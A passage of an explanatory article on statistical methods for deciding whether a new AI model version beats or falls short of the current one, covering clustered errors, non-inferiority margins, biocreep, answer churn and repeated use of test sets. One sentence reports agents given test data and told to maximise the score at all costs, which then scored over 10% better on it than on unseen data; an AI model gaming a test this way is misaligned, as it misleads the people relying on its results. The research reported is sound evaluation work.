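All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but benchmarks often ask several questions about one passage or take several tasks from one piece of software. A version that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so five questions about the same passage provide less information than five unrelated ones.

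Miller's solution is to add up the deviations within each group, or cluster, before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σᵢ(D_{i,c} − D̄) )² )

Here c stands for the cluster. If the differences within a cluster tend to go the same way, their sum is large and so is the standard error. With m questions per cluster, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between questions in the same cluster. If the invented benchmark consisted of 100 passages with five questions each, and ρ were 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 1.4 and the standard error would rise from 1.8 to 2.2 points.

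The effect can be much larger. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small maths model on school problems generated from templates, each of which can produce many problems with different details. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike than problems from the same template, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

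Qiu measured the scores of single models. In a paired comparison, a template that is hard for both versions largely cancels out, so clustering matters when the *difference* between the versions varies from cluster to cluster. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, it usually varied little (median ρ of 0.001), but the fourth and fifth models were an exception. They were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. Much of that gap came from a few subjects, however, and after Kotawala allowed for clustering by subject, detecting it required 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

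Whether that correction is right depends on what the company wants to know. If its users ask about exactly those 14 subjects, in those proportions, the 6.6-point gap is reliable. If the subjects stand in for many others, the relevant sample size is the 14 subjects rather than the 12,032 questions.

A correction based on so few clusters is unreliable. When all the tasks in Qiu's test came from one repository, resampling whole repositories produced intervals that never contained the true score, because the sample held no information about how repositories differ. A company can instead use results from earlier models to estimate the effect of clustering. Qiu used ten earlier submissions to a coding benchmark to predict how much clustering would widen the spread for a typical new submission, and the prediction was within 3% for samples from two or more repositories.

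### When the benchmark is small

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the distribution of the average of many independent results is close to a bell-shaped normal distribution. With few results, the average's distribution is lopsided, especially for scores near 0% or 100%, and the standard error is unreliable because it is estimated from those same few results. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the usual formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%.

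In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks on which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular method that draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the average changes, also did poorly. Because it only reuses observed results, its new samples can't include kinds of failure that a small benchmark happened to miss.

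For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval:

( p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy instead of from the score. For 19 right answers out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%. Another recommended option is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the results. After k right answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%.

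To compare two versions on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model whose parameters are each version's accuracy and the correlation between them. They draw 10,000 sets of parameter values, weight each set by how well it explains the observed answers, and use the weighted sets to calculate an interval for the difference in accuracy. In their simulations of small paired tests, this was the only kind of method whose intervals contained the true difference as often as their stated confidence level implied.

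The hypothetical candidate's 500 questions are enough for the usual method. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, tests with a nominal 5% false alarm rate had an actual rate within about a percentage point of that. But the method can mislead when the company splits the benchmark into small topics. Suppose 40 of the questions concern tax law, and the candidate corrects five of the old version's errors and makes no new ones. The usual formula gives a gain of 12.5 points, with an interval from +2 to +23, so the gain looks significant. Under the exact test, it is not significant at the 5% level, because five fair coin tosses would all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

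### A gate that no candidate could pass

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a stricter procedure for small gains. A researcher trains the old and new versions of a model several times, giving both the same random seed each time. (The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the data.) Each pair of runs gives one difference in score. The researcher may claim an improvement only if a bootstrap interval for these differences, adjusted for bias and skew, lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test on them gives p < 0.05.

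The sign-flip test assumes that if the change made no difference, each gain could just as easily have been a loss of the same size. The researcher reverses the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With k pairs there are 2^k combinations. The best possible result is k gains and no losses, and only two combinations then match it: the original and its mirror image. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2^k:

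| Pairs of runs | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

Du used three seeds throughout, so no improvement, however large, could have passed. In one experiment on classifying news headlines, the new version gained 1.03 points on average, with a bootstrap interval from 0.76 to 1.20, but the test returned p = 0.24. That figure is slightly below 0.25 because the test sampled the sign combinations at random. Du acknowledges that the protocol never declares significance with three seeds and presents this as deliberate caution. The protocol needs at least six seeds to detect any gain, and with six, all the differences must be positive. If the true gain were as large as the standard deviation of the differences, that would happen about 35% of the time. Du nevertheless suggests that five or more seeds give the protocol reasonable power to detect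 moderate gains.

The bootstrap half of the rule, by contrast, is too easy to pass. The average of values resampled from three differences can't be lower than the smallest difference, so the interval is above zero whenever all three are positive. If the two versions were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in eight.

If no candidate can pass a gate, the company is paying for runs that cannot change the verdict. Du is right that three runs are weak evidence for a gain of a point or two, but that could have been worked out with simple arithmetic before any training. The same test would be dangerous as a check for regressions, because even a candidate that lost 20 points in all three runs would get p = 0.25 and would not be flagged.

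The protocol's repeated training runs show whether a *method* of training tends to produce better models, but the company is deciding whether to release one model it has already trained. For that decision, it can apply the sign-flip test to benchmark questions instead of training runs. The invented candidate has 85 disagreements, so the smallest possible p-value is tiny and a real improvement can pass. On right-or-wrong answers, this test is the same as the coin-toss test above, which gave a p-value of 0.39.

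### A near-tie on Terminal-Bench 2.1

On October 1, 2026, Vals AI, a company that publishes its own tests of models, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27%. Both scores are multiples of 1/267, which suggests three attempts at each of the 89 tasks. If so, Claude Opus 5.5 led by one successful attempt, 234 to 233.

Vals AI's page does not give the number of tasks on which the models disagree, so a paired test requires assuming one. If they disagree on 10% of tasks, 89 tasks with one attempt each can reliably detect a gap of about 9 points. Three attempts per task would reduce that to about 5 points at best. The top seven models on the list are within 4.5 points of each other. Detecting a true gap of 0.37 points with one attempt per task would take about 56,000 tasks.

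Other leaderboards show that such an order means little. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 puts Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 83.8% to 83.2%, while Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard puts GPT-5.5 ahead by 83.4% to 83.1%. Both used the same two agent programs, and all four scores have a margin of error of at least 2 points. Larger gaps can also reverse. Vals AI puts GPT-6 Astra about 2 points above Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis's page for Terminal-Bench 2.1 puts Astra 1.5 points below, though differences in the test setup may explain some of that.

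Harder tasks may separate models better than more attempts at easy ones. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points when both use the Claude Code agent. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose developers wanted a harder test because models had mastered many of the older tasks, the lead is 12.7 points. Version 3.0 has fewer tasks and scores closer to 50%, which makes the standard error of a single run larger, but only by about a quarter.

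### Choosing the smallest gain that matters

Before running any tests, the company should decide how large a gain would change its decision. It has to judge this from the costs and the effect on users, because statistics alone can't determine it. For example, the company might decide that users would hardly notice a gain of less than 3 points on this benchmark, so a smaller gain wouldn't justify the costs and risks of a release. It would then plan a test that can detect a 3-point gain.

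For the invented candidate, that means about 1,500 questions with one answer each. With the existing 500 questions and ten answers each, the power is about 76%, which is close enough to 80% for many purposes. If the smallest useful gain were 1 point, the existing benchmark would be too small, because even with unlimited answers per question it would reliably detect only gains of about 2.8 points or more. In that case the company should not run the test as it stands, but could write more questions or base the decision on other evidence. The calculation requires a figure for how often the versions disagree, which the company can take from its last release.

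The order matters because a team that chooses its threshold after measuring a 1.8-point gain can easily persuade itself that 1.8 points is what users need. Calculating the test's power from the measured gain does not help either, because, as Kotawala explains, this only restates the p-value. Detecting a true gain of 1.8 points would take 4,100 questions, but that figure is not evidence that the true gain is 1.8. The interval runs from a small loss to a gain of 5 points.

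The 5% threshold also assumes one planned comparison, so it has to be stricter if the company tests many benchmarks and reports the best result.

A statistically significant gain can also be too small to justify a release. Suppose the company wrote thousands more questions and confirmed a gain of 1.8 points with a narrow confidence interval. The gain would be real but still below the 3 points the company had set as its minimum for a release. The candidate would need some other advantage, such as a lower running cost, and the money for the extra questions would have been better spent on finding out what the candidate does worse.

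## Testing whether the new version is worse

In the invented example, the candidate scored 1.8 points above the current version on 500 questions, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Before releasing the candidate, the company needs to know how much worse than the current version it could still be, given this result.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the company may release it only if the data contradict that assumption. The company first sets a non-inferiority margin Δ, the largest loss it would accept. If d is the true difference between the versions (candidate minus current), Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, write the two hypotheses as

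null hypothesis: d ≤ −Δ

alternative: d > −Δ

The company rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the one-sided 95% lower bound for d is above −Δ. This bound is the measured difference minus 1.645 standard errors. (The multiplier is smaller than the usual 1.96 because the whole 5% allowance for error goes to one side.) For the invented candidate, it is

1.8 − 1.645 × 1.84 = −1.2 points

The candidate therefore passes with a 2-point margin but fails with a 1-point margin. Because the bound is below zero, the company still hasn't shown that the candidate is better. The European Medicines Agency uses a stricter one-sided 97.5% bound for drug trials. That bound would be −1.8 here, so the candidate would still narrowly pass with a 2-point margin.

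A candidate that fails a test with a 1-point margin may still be no more than a point worse than the current version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) distinguishes rejected updates from inconclusive ones. The current version stays in place either way, but more data might clear an inconclusive candidate. The company has to plan any extra testing in advance, because repeating the test until the candidate passes would raise the chance of passing it wrongly.

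### Where the burden of proof lies

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare this test with two weaker rules. Suppose a candidate is truly 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points:

| Rule | Release if | Chance of releasing this candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured difference only | difference ≥ −Δ | 7% |
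| No detected harm | difference + 1.645 SE ≥ −Δ | 56% |
| Non-inferiority | difference − 1.645 SE ≥ −Δ | 0.08% |

A company that releases any candidate unless its tests find harm would release this one more than half the time. The non-inferiority rule instead gives a company that wants to release a reason to test more.

The price is that harmless candidates often fail. A candidate exactly as good as the current version would pass the 500-question test with a 2-point margin only 29% of the time. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the number of questions needed. For 80% power, it is

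n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × V / (d + Δ)²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single question (0.17 for the invented candidate) and d is the true difference the company expects. If the versions are equally good, the company needs about 2,600 questions for a 2-point margin and 10,500 for a 1-point margin. If the candidate is truly 1.8 points better, about 730 questions are enough for the 2-point margin.

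Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. Their test allowed an update to lower accuracy on each digit by at most 3 points. Every update failed the test, including some that raised average accuracy. They had 35 to 37 test images per digit, and at that size the general form of their bound is about 41 points below the measured difference. To pass, an update would have needed to gain about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible for a model that already gets about 95% right.

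### Better, no worse, or the same

A superiority test shows that the candidate is better, which requires a lower bound above zero or above the smallest gain that matters. A non-inferiority test shows only that any loss is smaller than the margin. An equivalence test shows that the difference is small in both directions, so it also needs an upper limit.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. The company checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. For the invented candidate, the interval runs from −1.2 to +4.8, so the test does not show equivalence with a margin of 2 or even 3 points, because the candidate may be better by more than the margin.

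Improvement is welcome in a test of maths or coding, so non-inferiority is usually the right standard for a release. Equivalence suits changes that should not affect the model's behaviour, such as moving it to new hardware or compressing it. It also suits measures where either an increase or a decrease can be a problem. For example, a model may become useless for ordinary medical questions if it refuses more requests, or help people do harm if it refuses fewer.

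### Choosing the margin before the results

The company should judge how much loss is tolerable, and set the margin, by what the loss would do to users. The EMA requires drug companies to justify their margins on both clinical and statistical grounds, and says no single rule can cover every case. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, describe how regulators apply the narrower of two limits. One requires the new drug to keep part of the old drug's benefit, typically at least half, and the other is the largest loss doctors would find acceptable.

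A model developer can reason in the same way. If the current version beat its predecessor by 4 points, a 2-point margin would allow the candidate to lose half of that improvement. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a comparison of compressed coding models, also bases its margin on a known difference. Its margin is 3 points, or about 16 of 542 tasks, and the smallest gain from using a 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 3-billion-parameter one was 5.2 points. The study usefully checks other margins and finds that its verdicts hold for any from 2.6 to 3.1 points. That range is narrow, so a company preferring 2 points might have reached different verdicts.

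A small loss in percentage points can be a large relative increase in errors. If the current version gets 95% of questions right, a 2-point loss raises the error rate from 5% to 7%, which is 40% more errors. Gladstone and Vach found much wider margins in drug trials with yes-or-no outcomes. The median margin was 10 points and the average success rate of the standard treatment was 82%, so a typical margin would allow failures to rise from 18% to 28%.

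Hong and colleagues warn that a margin should come from knowledge of the application, not from what the available data can satisfy. In their own demonstration, with models that recognise people's activities from phone sensors, they say they chose 3.6 points because the dataset was small. Pilot data from three people suggested that the less resource-intensive model would lose 1.5 points, but on data from 25 others it lost 7.2 and clearly failed the test.

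The company has to fix the margin before it sees the results, just as it does with the smallest useful gain. Brom (2026) fixed a 2-point margin before collecting the data for *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of models that choose between options. If a candidate passes its non-inferiority test with a lower bound above zero, the company may also call it better. But if the company sets out to show that the candidate is better and fails, it may not then invent a margin that the candidate meets.

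Accepting a possible loss makes sense only if users or the company get something in return, such as a lower price or faster answers. The company should measure that benefit too. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, cites dissolving stents as an example of how expected benefits may not appear, or a new device may do worse than the existing one. The stents were supposed to cause fewer late blood clots and require a shorter course of medication.

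### When a bad test is easy to pass

Noise makes non-inferiority harder to show, but a benchmark that scores good and bad models alike makes it easier. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. If a benchmark is so easy that both versions get almost everything right, or a faulty marking script fails every answer, the measured difference and its standard error will both be close to zero, so the candidate will pass however bad it is. Testing for superiority guards against this, because such a benchmark will not usually show an improvement.

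To guard against this in drug trials, the EMA suggests adding a placebo group where possible, although this is often unethical. A model developer can avoid the ethical problem by running a model it knows to be worse, such as a much smaller one, on the same questions. If the weak model also passes, the developer should throw out the result.

Mixing the groups has a similar effect. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same could happen in a test on live users if servers send some of the candidate's requests to the current version when the candidate is slow.

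### How small losses add up

Suppose the company lets each release score up to 2 points lower than the version it replaces. After five releases, the score could fall from 70% to 60%, even though every candidate passed its test.

A loss of the full 10 points is unlikely if each candidate gets only one test, because a candidate that is truly 2 points worse passes 5% of the time. Smaller losses are more likely to pass, especially in larger tests. A candidate that is truly 1 point worse passes about 14% of the time with 500 questions and about 78% of the time with 10,000. The larger test is working correctly, since a 1-point loss is within the margin, so the company cannot prevent this drift by measuring more precisely.

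Medical researchers call it biocreep when a slightly inferior treatment passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard for the next trial, where an even weaker treatment can pass. The closest parallel to model releases may be coronary stents and heart valves. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns that efficacy can decline if researchers test each generation of these devices only against the previous one and allow a loss each time.

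The evidence that biocreep happens is mixed. Gladstone and Vach examined the margins of 174 trials and simulated which treatments would pass. In their middle scenario, 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse than the standard. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being worse, though not necessarily by more than the margin. This result depends on which treatments are assumed to enter trials. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments were slightly better on average. They concluded that a general decline was not imminent, but still urged care with margins.

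Margins that are too loose need not cause a decline if most new treatments are improvements. Model developers can hope that most new versions will likewise improve on the abilities they are training for. They have less reason to expect this of a guardrail, a measure that need not improve but must not fall by more than its margin, because training may worsen it in exchange for gains elsewhere.

### Keeping an older version for comparison

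The remedy is to test each candidate against a fixed older version as well as the current one. In medicine, the original trial against a placebo can provide the fixed comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on that trial's results.

Comparing a new version only with the older one is a mistake, as shown by a simulation in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019). The simulation covered successive updates to software that diagnoses a disease, with a 5-point margin on both the share of ill people it detects and the share of healthy people it correctly clears. In one scenario, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated between updates. In another, the proposed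 updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between spells of decline and improvement. The table shows the share of healthy people whom the final approved version cleared, averaged over 50 runs. The results for ill people were almost the same.

| Each update compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
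| The first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last approved version did not prevent the steady decline. Comparing only with the first version did, but allowed later updates to lose much of what earlier ones had gained. Comparing with every approved version, under stricter control of repeated testing, worked well in both scenarios. In a third scenario, this method was slower to approve large improvements, and average performance over the whole period was 75.3%, compared with 77.0% when new versions were compared only with the last approved one.

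A developer can get most of the benefit from two comparisons, one with the current version and one with the best earlier version. It will occasionally need to update this fixed reference, and Lonkar shows how to keep the total loss under control. Each new reference must itself pass a "bridge test" against the previous one, with its own margin. If the candidate may lose ε against the latest reference, and the bridge tests allowed losses of ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, then

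total loss since the first reference ≤ ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …

If the margin for candidates is 2 points and two bridge tests each allowed a loss of 1 point, the total loss can be at most 4 points, however many releases there have been, provided no test has wrongly passed a version. Lonkar's method limits the chance of a wrong pass across the whole series. If the company adopts a new reference only after showing that it is at least as good as the old one, the limit stays at 2 points. However, Lonkar compares protected abilities only with the fixed reference, so a candidate could lose gains made since that reference was set and still pass. Comparing the candidate with the current version as well guards against this.

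The sum works only if every test uses the same measure on the same kind of questions, so the developer has to rerun the old reference after any repair to the benchmark or update to a model grader, the language model that scores another model's answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that, in three model families, the share of judgements that changed was 12, 14 and 35 percentage points higher between grader versions than between repeated runs of one version.

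It is safest to run the candidate, the current version and the reference at the same time. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* uses this idea to find the shortest effective course of a treatment, and avoids biocreep by comparing all the possible lengths in one trial. Comparing the candidate with an older model will usually take more questions, because the two tend to disagree more often. If they disagree on 30% of questions instead of 17%, the company needs nearly twice as many questions for the same precision.

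### What an average conceals

Even a candidate that passes both comparisons may get many questions wrong that the current version gets right. These are called negative flips, and the invented candidate has 38 of them despite its net gain.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) traces earlier work on the problem. In 2021, Yan and colleagues proposed a way to train image classifiers to avoid negative flips. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues found negative flips in updates to language models and built an add-on that reduced them by up to 40%. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers dropped from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Cacioli objects that ordinary counts of negative flips rely on one answer per question, so they mix real losses with prediction noise. The A/A test suggests that about 30 of the invented candidate's 38 negative flips could be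 noise.

In April 2026, Cacioli tried to separate the two. The study used 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, and each model answered every question ten times. Cacioli then applied the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For each question it is

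(new share correct − old share correct) / S_diff

where S_diff is the standard error of the difference, estimated from how consistent the repeated answers were. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The share of questions with a reliable change, in either direction, is the churn.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
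| Questions reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Subject with more losses than gains | Physics | Law |

Average scores rose by 1.6 and 2.8 points in the two pairs of versions, but results changed on more than a fifth of the questions. A physics student who switched to Llama 3.1 because of its better average would probably have got worse answers. The questions that changed in one pair were almost unrelated to those that changed in the other (a correlation of 0.11), so a developer can't learn which subjects to check from someone else's release.

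Testing each question once would have missed much of this. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the results with single answers at temperature zero. Of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single answers. If a model's chance of answering correctly falls from 90% to 60%, its most likely answer may still be right, and a single answer at temperature zero would then show no change. The single answers also showed a change on 329 questions, but 83 of these (25%) had not reliably changed.

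The churn figures are probably too high. Cacioli uses one value of S_diff for each pair, averaged over all questions, including the many that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, so a change of two correct answers in ten counts as reliable. On a question that both versions get right half the time, chance alone would produce a change that large in about half of comparisons. Cacioli reports finding even more change with separate estimates for each level of difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

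Noise is a poor explanation for the biggest changes. Half of the changed questions moved by at least five answers in ten for Llama and at least nine in ten for Qwen. That half makes up about 11% of the benchmark for Llama and about 14% for Qwen.

Some of the changes in score depend on where the scores started. Of the questions Llama 3 rarely got right, 163 reliably improved and none got worse, while 105 of those it nearly always got right got worse and none improved. A perfect score can only fall, and some perfect scores were partly luck. This shift toward the middle would affect every subject, so it does not explain why one model family got worse at physics and the other at law.

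Cacioli also checked the counts against chance by shuffling the labels "old" and "new". Qwen's 254 losses were within the range that shuffling could produce, which had an upper limit of 299. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changes would give almost exactly the same limit. The check therefore seems to test whether gains and losses are balanced, and provides little evidence about whether the losses are real. The paper gives conflicting counts for Llama. The 10.3% loss rate amounts to 206 losses, but the check uses 270, and only the larger number exceeds the limit of 229.

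The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Cacioli ran them in compressed form. He left more than half of the questions in each pair out of the detailed analysis because the models' scores on them were stuck at zero or 100%. The study is good evidence that a small average gain can hide large movements in both directions, but its figures of 21% and 28% are not reliable forecasts for a leading model.

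Churn matters when the losses are concentrated in something users depend on. Churn alone is not a fault, since a much better model will also change many answers. A company should group the reliable losses by subject and type of task, and read them. Cacioli recommends collecting at least three answers per question instead of one, which adds little compute. That helps with totals, but if each version has an even chance of answering a question correctly, the standard error of the difference would still be about 41 percentage points, so only a near-complete reversal would stand out. To judge individual questions, the company needs at least ten answers to each.

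If the losses cluster in physics, the company can write new physics questions and run a separate non-inferiority test on them. At the invented candidate's rate of disagreement, a test with a 2-point margin would need about 2,600 physics questions. Few companies can do this for every subject, so they have to choose the subjects where a decline would harm their users most.

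## Judging many benchmarks and many candidates at once

A release review usually covers many areas, such as maths, coding, law and tone, and often several candidates. Each extra comparison makes it more likely that at least one will show a gain by chance.

Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the current version on 20 independent benchmarks. A two-sided 5% test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain on each one, so the chance of at least one significant gain is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The chance of at least one significant loss is the same. A company that announces only its significant gains would therefore have at least one to announce in about two out of five releases that changed nothing. Scores on real benchmarks are often correlated, as two coding tests tend to be, which lowers the 40% somewhat but leaves it far above 2.5%.

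### The best of eight candidates

Choosing between candidates causes a similar problem. Suppose a company trains eight equally good candidates, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. Some candidates will score above their true level by luck, and the company will pick the highest. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will look about 2.1 points better than it is. This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates:

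| Equally good candidates | Average luck in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 8 | 2.1 points |
| 27 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

If eight candidates and the current version are equally good and their scores are equally noisy, the highest-scoring candidate will look significantly better than the current version about one time in eight. For a single candidate chosen in advance, the figure is one in 40.

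Picking the highest scorer is still sensible if the candidates differ in true ability. Suppose their true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner will then score about 2.6 points above the average candidate but will truly be only about 0.8 points better. The company should release that candidate but should not treat the 2.6-point lead as its true advantage.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. The site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the month before it released Llama 4.

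The researchers entered one model twice to measure the effect of luck alone. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but that gap may reflect a real difference in quality as well as luck.

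Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is convincing regardless of who ran it. The researchers recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions. Inside a company, the team can serve the same purpose by stating in the release report how many candidates it tested.

### Retesting the winner

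The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions, then compare it with the current version on questions not used to choose it. The winner's luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, so the comparison is unbiased and needs no correction for the seven losing candidates. Rerunning the winner on the original questions is not enough, because any luck from data noise would remain.

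*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often apparent gains are false when choosing among updates, using conventional prediction models instead of language models. The simplest rule accepted the best of several updates whenever it improved the score on the data used to choose it. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on separate data. The share was 38% to 64% for gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above 2 points. A company should also expect small gains to be false more often than large ones, but it cannot reuse these thresholds because they depend on how noisy its own tests are.

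Sunaryono's alternative splits the data into three parts, selects an update using two of them, and tests it on the third, rotating until each part has been used for testing. It accepts an update only if the lower bound on the pooled gain exceeds a minimum. At most 1.7% of accepted updates were false improvements. The rotation makes good use of scarce data, but the selected update may differ between rounds, so the result measures the selection method more than any particular model. For a company with one finished model to release, a reserved set of questions gives a more direct answer.

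### How a test set wears out

A reserved set of questions is fresh only the first time the team uses it. If the winner fails and the team adjusts it and tries again on the same questions, the new version depends partly on the first result. After enough rounds, a candidate can fit the quirks of those questions even if nobody on the team has seen them.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an extreme example from machine learning contests, in which competitors submit answers and see a score. A competitor who knows nothing about the subject can submit many sets of random answers to thousands of yes-or-no questions, keep the sets that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote on each question. Each of these sets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up the advantages. The combined entry scores well above 50% on the leaderboard but only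 about 50% on new questions. With k submissions and n questions, the leaderboard score's excess over 50% grows in proportion to √(k/n).

Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so competitors learn nothing from small chance variations. In the practical version, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference. For the basic version with a suitable fixed margin, they prove that the worst-case error grows roughly in line with the cube root of log(k)/n. This error rises far more slowly with k than it does on an ordinary leaderboard. Applying the practical version to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest hardly changed the ranking, because the competitors had not overfitted much.

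Other evidence on ordinary test-set reuse is also fairly reassuring. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reviews studies that built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models scored lower on the new sets, mainly because the new images were different, but their ranking held. Fregonara and colleagues also trained 36,000 small models to measure the effect of choosing training settings on the test set itself. In the main results, the average inflation in scores was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Rankings barely changed as long as the researchers tuned every model the same way.

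This is less reassuring for a release decision. On the image benchmarks, the inflation was about half a standard deviation, which matters when the gain is no larger than the noise. Stable rankings among eight different model designs are also weak evidence that a ranking of two versions a point apart is reliable.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, identify a further risk when a benchmark reports several scores. Few submissions set a new record on a single overall score, but many more can be the best under some weighting of separate scores for maths, coding and safety, and each such submission reveals something new about the hidden questions. Allouah and Duchi attacked four collections of language model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models. When the attacker saw the separate task scores of every submission that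 no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, it won a false first place in 95% of trials on average. The figure was 49% when it saw only new records in the overall score. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem, but a team that studies 20 separate scores after each attempt is getting the riskier kind of feedback.

A company can reduce the risk by telling developers less about their test results. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight datasets and told them only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 test questions and up to 50 attempts, the method guarantees with 95% confidence that the first record score is within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh within 4.7. In a separate experiment,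 the researchers gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result on that data was more than 10% better than on data the agents had never seen.

For a release, this suggests that a separate team should hold the final questions, report only a pass or a fail, and replace the questions regularly. Replacing them also makes the test fairer to new candidates. If the company chose the current version for its high score on the same questions, part of that score was luck, so an equally good candidate will tend to score lower.

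### Three corrections on one table

A company that wants to make several claims from one set of results can use a stricter threshold for each. Suppose a candidate scores higher than the current version on five benchmarks, with these p-values:

| Benchmark | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
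| Maths | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Science | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Writing | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Law | 0.400 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, the company would claim four gains.

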